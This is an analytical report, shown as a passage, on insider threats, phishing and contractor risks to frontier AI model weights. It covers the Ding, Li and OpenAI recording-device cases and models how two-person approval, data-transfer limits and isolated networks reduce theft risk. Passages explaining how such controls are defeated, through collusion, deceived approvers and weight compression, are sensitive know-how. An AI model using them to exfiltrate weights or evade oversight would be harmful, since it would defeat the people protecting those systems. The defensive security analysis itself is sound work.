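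According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, so Ding appeared to be working there while he was in China. In December 2023, Google questioned Ding about some newer uploads and accepted his signed statement that he had deleted the files. It later learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. By then, the first copying had gone unnoticed for about a year and a half.

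A weights file is far larger, so a company might notice someone copying it sooner, but a favour like the colleague's would be just as useful to someone stealing weights. Like the academics who lent their keys to a stranger, the colleague may have seen nothing wrong with the favour.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that Li copied confidential files about its Grok models shortly before leaving for a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, Li had just sold about $7 million of company shares. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, but the order was not a finding that the theft happened. xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited several xAI employees to obtain secrets. In February 2026, the judge dismissed that suit because it did not plausibly allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI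 to file a new version.

CERT's researchers found that insiders who stole from their companies usually wanted the material for a new job or a business of their own. Ding's conviction and the allegations against Li fit this pattern.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The most detailed case at an AI company is unresolved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believed someone had installed it two days earlier. Company leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan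 was not authorized to enter it.

Prosecutors say Alfozan began preparing weeks earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the complaint and other news reports, he used a workplace tool between 17 August and 16 September to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where executives met outside partners. A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

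Someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife allegedly asked about building and hiding a recorder. On 5 October, five days after the discovery, cameras showed Alfozan entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag left in another room and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identity documents. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

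The alleged searches show how an internal AI assistant can help a disloyal employee, who can find out immediately where executives meet without the risk of making colleagues curious. The assistant also keeps a record of questions, which gave investigators evidence and could in principle have given OpenAI an early warning, for example through an alert for repeated questions about meetings the employee was not invited to.

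The alleged recruitment is more ambiguous. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to hire Alfozan for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), the Associated Press reports that Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that he also exchanged messages with representatives of a Saudi ministry. Foreign companies may legitimately try to hire American engineers, and the published messages don't establish whether this was an ordinary job search or part of a longer effort to gain a source inside OpenAI.

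Alfozan's lawyers stress that he is charged only with intercepting conversations, an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. In a November motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), they said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was over. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of which might contain trade secrets. According to Focal News, they also found AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content.

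If the recordings cover all of September, the device in the television can't have made most of them, because it was there for only about two days. That would mean OpenAI found this device quickly but had missed other recording for weeks.

The two sides also disagree about whether Alfozan intended to flee. Prosecutors point to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The defence says he bought them for two months of paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged installation. It also says he was close to becoming a US citizen after 15 years in the country. Prosecutors say that after his arrest, Saudi officials bought his wife and son tickets for an earlier flight.

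Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held, then released him in late November on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Tse was assessing the evidence at a bail hearing, and a jury has yet to decide the charge. Prosecutors asked at another hearing on 3 December for Alfozan to be returned to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

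OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This was an early statement, and the company had an interest in reassuring its customers. Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). A recorder can't capture a weights file, but it can reveal who has access and which projects they discuss, which would make anyone later approaching one of those people more convincing.

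### Staff warnings about access at OpenAI

The arrest did not surprise some former OpenAI employees. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cites five unnamed people familiar with the company. They said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

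Their main complaint was that information was too widely available inside the company. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", and anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have discouraged a thief, but an AI agent can now search that much material quickly. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

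OpenAI answered that the monorepo does not hold all its code or critical details of its models, including the weights. It said much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Reuters also reported, citing one person, that the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August 2026.

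The reply is relevant but incomplete. Keeping the weights out of the monorepo means that nobody can copy a model just by reading the company's code. But the reply omits how many people can access the separate stores that hold the weights, and how many can change software on the machines that use them. Wide access to code also helps an intruder work out which systems and colleagues to target next.

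Five sources show that some staff were worried, but not how common the worry was among the company's thousands of present and former employees. People who left over a disagreement may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has made a similar complaint under his own name. He said he had sent the board a memo calling the company's security inadequate against foreign governments. OpenAI disputed his account of the company and denied that the memo had led to his dismissal.

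An earlier breach gives the complaints some support. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. Two unnamed sources said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told staff but not the public, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was involved. The report did not establish whether the hacker had deceived an employee. The breach stayed secret for over a year, so counts based on public reports may miss similar incidents.

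### Phishing and false applicants

In an October 2024 report on misuse of its products, OpenAI disclosed a phishing campaign against its own staff. A suspected Chinese group had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed employees a malicious attachment. OpenAI said its filters stopped the messages to corporate accounts. The group also wrote to personal addresses, which an employer's filters don't protect.

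In May 2024, Proofpoint described a campaign that used the same malicious software to target fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. Neither report gives a failure rate for AI staff, because a message blocked by the filter doesn't show how the recipient would have responded.

Criminals have had more success with employees' social media. In 2023 and 2024, they took over the X accounts of several senior OpenAI staff, including Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, to promote a fake cryptocurrency. How they got in is not public. A hijacked X account gives no access to weights, but an attacker could use it to send a colleague a message that looks genuine.

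Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing with the US financial regulator that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more to do so. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the passage and notes that the filing also warns of state-backed actors and competitors putting pressure on staff after they join.

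Companies list many possible problems in this part of a share filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a general warning is weak evidence. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and a company can face legal action for misleading investors. But Anthropic gave no numbers, so readers can't tell whether it screened out nearly all of the false applicants or only the careless ones, or whether any were hired.

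### Contractors, data vendors and evaluators

Outside firms account for a large share of the known incidents, though none of the published ones involved the theft of frontier weights.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. The group reportedly got in partly by using the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group could send the model questions but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access.

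Data vendors hold other secrets, including project documents that can show what a developer is trying to teach its models. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplied training data to Meta, Google and xAI, had carelessly left confidential project documents in online files that anyone with the link could open. In spring 2026, attackers breached Mercor, another training data supplier, through a compromised piece of widely used open-source software. Staff could hardly have been expected to notice the tampering. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach.

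Some incidents began with suppliers or contractors. In November 2025, attackers used text-message phishing to deceive an employee at Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, and copied names, email addresses and other details of some of OpenAI's business customers. OpenAI said the data included no passwords, keys or conversations, and it stopped using Mixpanel. In January 2024, an Anthropic contractor sent a file of customer names and account balances to the wrong person, with no attacker involved.

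These cases suggest that suppliers are easier to breach than the systems that hold weights. They don't prove that contractors are less careful than employees, because laws and contracts often require companies to report a supplier's loss of customer data, but companies have no comparable duty to publish every mistake by their own researchers.

### Former intelligence officers and closed-off offices

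AI companies have responded to the risk of espionage by hiring former intelligence and law enforcement staff. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

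The companies also restrict access to parts of their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces", areas reserved for people on a particular project, and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Some of these details come from people the newspaper did not name.

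Such barriers address weaknesses that the workplace audits exposed. A friendly colleague can't let a visitor into a project area if the door requires the visitor's own authorisation. The barriers are less useful against someone who is authorised to enter, and having them in place does not prove that they work. The alleged recordings at OpenAI took place more than a year after Mahairas arrived in August 2025, in a room that Alfozan was not supposed to enter.

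Partitions that limit each person to one project may also slow a company's progress, because researchers learn from one another. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, argued on X that companies in such close competition would not give up speed for security. Keeping weights in a restricted store should slow research less than keeping colleagues apart, since most researchers can do their work without copying the model.

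### What companies promise about insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of safeguards in that policy. After the revision, the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request more access. The standard also excluded insiders working for a state.

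The exclusion therefore covered many of the people a recruiter would most want. Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered its standard just before having to meet it. In its favour, Anthropic published the change, and promising precisely what it can deliver is more useful than overpromising. It also adopted controls that should hinder insiders anyway, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

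In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An accompanying plan sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff or AI models. That would extend monitoring to the people the 2025 standard excluded, but it is a goal for detecting misconduct, not a commitment that those people could not steal the weights.

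The other companies describe insiders in ways that are hard to compare:

| Company | Published position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 standard excluded sophisticated insiders; 2026 plan aims to search development records for worrying behaviour |
| OpenAI | More than one person must approve access to storage that holds weights (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability; SL3 and above cover insiders (2025) |
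| Meta | Would restrict a model that reached its highest risk level to a small number of experts (2025) |

OpenAI describes a specific control, Google DeepMind describes a target, and Meta describes a response to a future danger. None of the companies reports in these documents how many people can access the weights or what happened when testers posed as a disloyal employee. Those two facts would reveal the most about the actual risk.

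Governments have started to make companies' security promises more uniform. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to protect against insider threats and to run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Both measures make it harder for companies to omit insider threats entirely, but companies still have considerable freedom to decide how much protection is enough.

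### Gladstone's interviews on security culture

In *Defense in Depth*, a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, Gladstone AI reported that many technical staff at frontier companies privately thought their employer's security could not withstand a sustained attempt at theft by a sophisticated attacker. Gladstone, a small American company that briefs government officials on AI, spoke to more than 200 people for the report over about a year, including government employees, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

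Gladstone had unusual access, and anonymity probably let people admit things they would not have said in public. But Gladstone did not choose its interviewees at random, and employees who agree to speak privately to a company that warns about AI are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The total of 200 covers everyone Gladstone consulted, not just AI company staff, and those staff may not all have seen how their employer protected its weights. A researcher may know that colleagues share files carelessly without knowing what the security team can detect.

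Readers can't check how many people made each complaint, which companies they worked for, or whether the companies had already fixed the problem. Gladstone's report was also a work of advocacy, since it called for strict government controls on AI development. A 2025 follow-up, *America's Superintelligence Project*, relied on similar conversations and redacted some of its technical findings. Hiding an unfixed weakness may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the weakness is.

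The Reuters report and Aschenbrenner's complaint both make it more credible that security at some companies lagged behind the value of their models. These accounts may not be independent, because the same few former employees may have spoken to Gladstone, to reporters and to one another. The interviews are reasonable evidence that informed people inside AI companies were worried in 2023 and 2024. They can't show how often security failed, and they are too old to show how OpenAI or Anthropic protects its weights at the end of 2026.

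## Estimating the risk to model weights from lab staff and contractors

Estimates of the risk to model weights have to use failure rates measured at hospitals, universities and other firms. The general patterns are probably the most applicable to AI labs. In nearly every workforce studied, the choice of phishing lure affected failure rates more than training did, and most failures came from people who rarely failed. The exact percentages don't transfer well, because they depend on the lure, the mail filter and what each study counted as a failure.

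### What is different about AI companies

In this table, "measured" means someone counted outcomes at another kind of organisation, and "inferred" means someone made a judgement based on cases, expert opinion or general reasoning.

| Feature of AI companies | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Little protection against a message that fits the job | Measured at two organisations; inferred for AI staff |
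| Hardware keys | Far fewer stolen logins, but no effect on a willing insider | Measured among Google users and at Cloudflare; inferred for AI staff |
| High pay | Bribes less tempting; other motives unchanged | Inferred |
| Valuable targets | More attempts, from more patient attackers | Inferred |
| Open research culture | Strangers' technical questions seem normal | Inferred |
| Fast hiring | More unfamiliar colleagues and more openings for false applicants | Inferred |
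| Shared social circles | More recruiters whom the target already trusts | Inferred |
| Many vendors | More accounts that the company doesn't control | Inferred from incidents |

The evidence that technical skill makes AI staff harder to deceive is weak. In F-Secure's phishing test, technical staff clicked on the emails at least as often as their colleagues. When students phoned researchers at Twente, nearly half of those who had not been warned ran an unknown program.

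High pay probably reduces the risk of theft only a little, since many known spies had motives other than money. Linwei Ding was earning a Google engineer's salary when he copied the company's secrets.

Fast hiring and shared social circles both affect whom employees trust. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half the employees have been there less than a year, so an unfamiliar name in a message gives them no reason for suspicion. AI researchers also move between the same few companies and keep friends at the ones they leave. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of the 27 Americans recruited as spies since 1990, so a recruiter could exploit these friendships. But close colleagues might also notice sooner that something is wrong, and no study shows whether this outweighs the added risk.

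### Employees and contractors

A reasonable working estimate is that employees will fall for 4% to 24% of well-targeted phishing messages. About 4% of the Cloudflare staff who received the fake login texts in 2022 gave up a password, and 24% of German university employees clicked on messages that a researcher had written for them by hand. Both figures were measured, but applying them to AI lab staff is an inference. Because the lower figure counts passwords and the higher one counts clicks, an attacker who needs a password would probably see a rate nearer 4%. There is no comparable range for recruitment, because nobody has counted the employees who turned a recruiter down.

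No one has measured a failure rate for contractors. The Coinbase case suggests that outsourced workers may be easier to bribe than AI engineers, who usually earn much more, but this is an inference.

The harm a contractor's mistake could do depends on the job. A data vendor's workers seldom have any way to reach the weights, while a cloud provider's engineers may maintain the machines that hold them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires outside partners that run its models to have equivalent security controls, including penetration tests, approval for access and protections against insiders. Anthropic has not published how well its partners meet these requirements. It is sensible to assume that cloud engineers pose the same risk as employees with similar access.

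### The chance that at least one person fails

If each of n people independently fails with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because (1 − p)^n is the chance that none of them fail.

| Failure rate per person | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82% | 17% | 60% |
| 8.3% | 58% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

The lowest rate is the click rate for the suspended-account message at UC San Diego Health. Even at that rate, at least one person in a group of 50 would probably click. The drop from 10% to 8.3% is about what embedded training achieved there, and it hardly changes the chance that someone in a group of that size clicks.

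People don't decide independently, and this can change the estimate substantially. Suppose an attacker's story suits a team well half the time, giving each person a 19% chance of clicking, and badly the other half, giving each a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of 50 people clicks falls from 99.5% to about 70%, because the clicks are concentrated in the attacks that suit the team. The chance falls further if an employee warns colleagues, and rises if the attacker learns from each refusal and tries a better story.

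### Why a click is not a theft

In Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, the two researchers call people the usual weak point of information systems. But deceiving someone is only the start of a theft, whose overall chance is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the steps before it succeeded:

theft = at least one failure × usable access × reaching the weights × copying unstopped

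Suppose the chance of at least one failure is 60%, and invent values of 20%, 10% and 20% for the other steps. The chance of a theft is then about 0.24%, or one in 400. Different defences change different factors:

| Factor | Defences that lower it |
|---|---|
| At least one person fails | Training, reminders, warning banners |
| The failure gives usable access | Hardware keys, blocking of unapproved programs, strict help-desk rules |
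| The access reaches the weights | Fewer authorised people, two-person approval, separate networks |
| Copying goes unstopped | Limits on outgoing data, isolated machines, monitoring |

In this example, training that cut each person's failure rate by 12% would lower the chance of a theft from 0.24% to 0.22%. Hardware keys that cut the second factor in the estimate from 20% to 2% would lower the chance of a theft to 0.024%. The inputs are invented, so the exact results mean little, but the comparison shows why a control that blocks a later step almost completely matters more than small improvements in click rates.

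The product is too low if a second or third click gives the attacker extra chances. It also describes only one campaign. An attacker who ran 50 independent campaigns with the same odds would have about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, though some could have gone undetected or undisclosed.

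A recruited insider who already has access to the weights only needs to get them out of the system. The only remaining barriers are limits on what that person can do alone and on what can leave the system.

### Fewer people with access

RAND suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights at SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output, up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 could copy them. Access would not be permanent, so a person who changed projects would lose it unless someone renewed it.

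Most researchers need to use a model, which doesn't require reading the file that contains its weights. A company can replace access to that file with a small set of reviewed functions. One could accept text and return the model's answer, and another could let a researcher adjust the model during training without seeing its weights. RAND warns that functions that seem harmless can leak all the weights. For example, a function that returns a single weight on request will return all of them if someone calls it enough times.

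To see how much a smaller group reduces the risk, suppose each authorised person has a 1% chance of being disloyal. This rate is invented and probably too high, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| People with access | At least one disloyal | At least two disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

Reducing the group with access to the weights from 300 people to 20 greatly lowers the risk from rare events such as disloyalty, but it does less against common mistakes. If each person has a 10% chance of clicking a phishing link, the chance that at least one of the 20 clicks is still 88%. A smaller group also makes strict sign-in and help-desk rules easier to apply.

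No frontier company has published how many people had access to its weights before and after reducing that number, so the benefit at AI companies is inferred. The closest comparison is Twitter, which restricted access to user data only after the alleged Saudi spying. Any count of who has access also has to include AI agents.

Restricting access to the weights affects some researchers more than others. Someone who studies how users respond to a model may never notice the restriction, but many popular tools for debugging and interpretability research require the full weights. This trade-off divided RAND's experts over whether to reduce to the low tens the number of people with access. Better interfaces would ease it, but they still need to be built.

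### Two-person approval

Anthropic says an employee who needs access to its weights must sign in with a hardware key, give a written reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one account therefore can't reach the weights with that account alone.

The rule also has to cover the software that guards the weights, because an engineer who can change that software unchecked could remove the approval step. RAND would require at least two people to approve each change to sensitive code, with no emergency override that lets one person skip the check.

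In the example with 50 people, two-person approval appears to cut the risk from 39% to 9%, because a theft now needs two disloyal people instead of one. If only one person in a thousand were disloyal, it would cut the risk from about 5% to about 0.1%. These figures would make two-person approval one of the most powerful controls available, but it is weaker in practice because one disloyal person can try to recruit or deceive a colleague.

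Collusion breaks the assumption that people become disloyal independently. A recruiter who has won over one engineer can ask for an introduction to a friend, or a government can pressure two employees at once. Suppose that a lone disloyal person among the 50 has a 20% chance of winning over a colleague. The chance of two disloyal people then rises from 9% to about 15%.

A disloyal engineer could get past the rule alone by deceiving the approver. An approver who trusts a colleague may accept a plausible reason without checking it, as the Google employee who scanned Ding's badge may have done. If a false request is approved half the time, the chance that someone gets past the rule without collusion is about 24%. Half is a guess, but it is plausible given how many university staff at Twente handed their office keys to a stranger.

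RAND's SL4 requires a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the software guarding the weights takes effect. The delay is meant to guard against attackers who control several employees' computers, as at Binance, by giving someone who notices an unexpected approval the next morning time to block the change.

A commenter on Ladish and Heim's post proposed requiring approval from more people than the largest number of spies the company expects to have. Among 50 people with a 1% chance of disloyalty each, the chance that at least three are disloyal is 1.4%. The commenter, who had worked at two large technology companies, wanted to combine this rule with hardware and software built in-house, and called the combination very costly.

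Requiring approval by two people is much less of a burden. If 50 researchers each made two requests a day and each request took an approver five minutes, the checks would take about eight hours of staff time a day. Researchers could lose more time than that waiting for approval, especially at night. Approvers who see a hundred routine requests a day might also stop reading them. Anthropic has not published figures for requests, refusals or false requests that its testers got approved, so the benefit of two-person approval at an AI company is still only inferred from its design.

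### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are very large and most of what researchers need to take out is small. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years. The limit applies equally to a phished account, a bribed engineer and two colluding approvers, as long as none of them can change it.

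A thief may need only a much smaller file than the original weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shrank models by well over 16 times with little loss, so companies should set data-transfer limits far below what the original file size suggests. RAND had already recommended treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

An allowance can also be too generous to prevent theft. RAND suggests that each researcher might receive one gigabyte a month, with no more than 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. That is far above the 1% annual ceiling for all users combined that RAND suggests in the same passage. A company therefore needs to limit the total as well as each account.

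The best evidence from an AI company is encouraging, but there is little of it. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outbound data as preliminary and experimental. It expected to tighten them until even an intruder who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Installing the limits had also forced the company to learn how data left its network, which improved its ability to detect intruders. Anthropic did not disclose how strict the limits were or whether any test had beaten them.

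Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives a more mixed assessment of the limits. Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's revised policy but was expressing personal views, thought they were a fairly good bet, but that the effort spent on them may have drawn attention from the many small, dull improvements that protect against several kinds of attack. Karnofsky also thought Anthropic would probably have met its 2025 standard without the limits, because that standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. The limits may therefore be most valuable against the authorised staff whom the standard left out.

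Some of RAND's experts thought limits on how much data can leave a system were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups could be right about different systems. A researcher who takes out a table of results will rarely reach the limit, but one who studies a model's internal calculations may produce terabytes of data. A public service also has to send answers to millions of customers, so RAND's approach there is to restrict the kind of data that can leave, allowing only the model's output.

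### Isolated machines

An isolated machine has no connection to the internet or the company's ordinary network. In RAND's version, engineers can work freely with the weights inside a secure room, but the company disables wireless connections and ports and stops anyone from carrying electronic devices in or out. People can leave with only what they remember or have on paper, which is far too little to rebuild a model. The room therefore protects against remote attackers and most authorised insiders.

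The security of an isolated network still depends on the people with access to it, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme shows. RAND lists the programme among the heavily protected targets that attackers have breached, and cites reports that a recruited insider helped get the Stuxnet malware into an isolated plant. Stealing weights differs from that attack because the thief has to get an enormous file out of the network, not just a program into it.

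Anthropic set out to estimate how isolation would affect productivity by building a small imitation of its main research systems under extreme security, according to its *Previous goals*. In May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, but had put little effort into the matching physical security. It also planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future".

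This is real progress since May, but it doesn't settle the question. Anthropic has not published how much this reduces productivity, and running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing all research that way. This is because a service can pass text in and out through one narrow connection, while researchers constantly need new code, data and help from colleagues. Each transfer causes a delay and creates a possible route for stealing the weights.

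*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests special hardware that would itself protect the weights, which might reduce the number of people and the amount of software that need to be trustworthy. Such hardware is still a proposal, and the same agenda calls protection against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

### Whether companies can afford the controls

The dispute is mainly about protection against the most capable states. The available evidence suggests that companies can afford more modest controls. Anthropic (2026) reports that it implemented its ASL-3 safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks in May 2025, and it said its extra code reviews had not significantly slowed its engineers. These are the company's own judgements, and it has an interest in looking both safe and fast, but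 they are hard to reconcile with a claim that two-person approval would be ruinous.

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next level of dangerous capability within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Stopping skilled employees with authorised access had already been unrealistic in the time available for ASL-3.

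Anthropic argues in its policy against bearing that cost alone. If one careful company slows down and the others don't, it says, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports a second argument from Anthropic, that when a finding of danger triggers very expensive security, a company has a reason not to make that finding.

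Critics replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* dispute this reasoning, although they mostly discuss Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. One calls the change a broken promise on which people had based career decisions. Another objects that companies treat political will as outside their control, when their leaders could help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A third points to the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stand to make from its share listing. That financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from outside the company, though it doesn't make the competitive argument wrong.

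Thiergart takes a position between these. She favours a rapid effort to make SL5 possible, with government help, because she expects rivals to have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the most advanced models. But she thinks copying the government's methods would fail, because dividing information as strictly as secret programmes do would reduce productivity too much, official clearances take too long, and many essential staff are not US citizens. She suggests rewarding companies that reach a high level of security, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules.

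Speed is also a poor reason to neglect security if a theft would erase the company's lead. Suppose a set of controls slows research by 5%, or about two and a half weeks a year, and a theft would shorten the lead by six months. The controls would then save as much time as they take, on average, if they cut the annual chance of theft by ten percentage points. A company that thinks its risk is only 1% a year would not find that convincing, because the controls could cut its risk by at most one point.

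This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, most of which would fall on people outside the company. Competition therefore pushes each developer to spend less on protection than the public would want, even if its managers estimate the risk correctly. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but the delay would remain and the rule would be difficult to enforce abroad.
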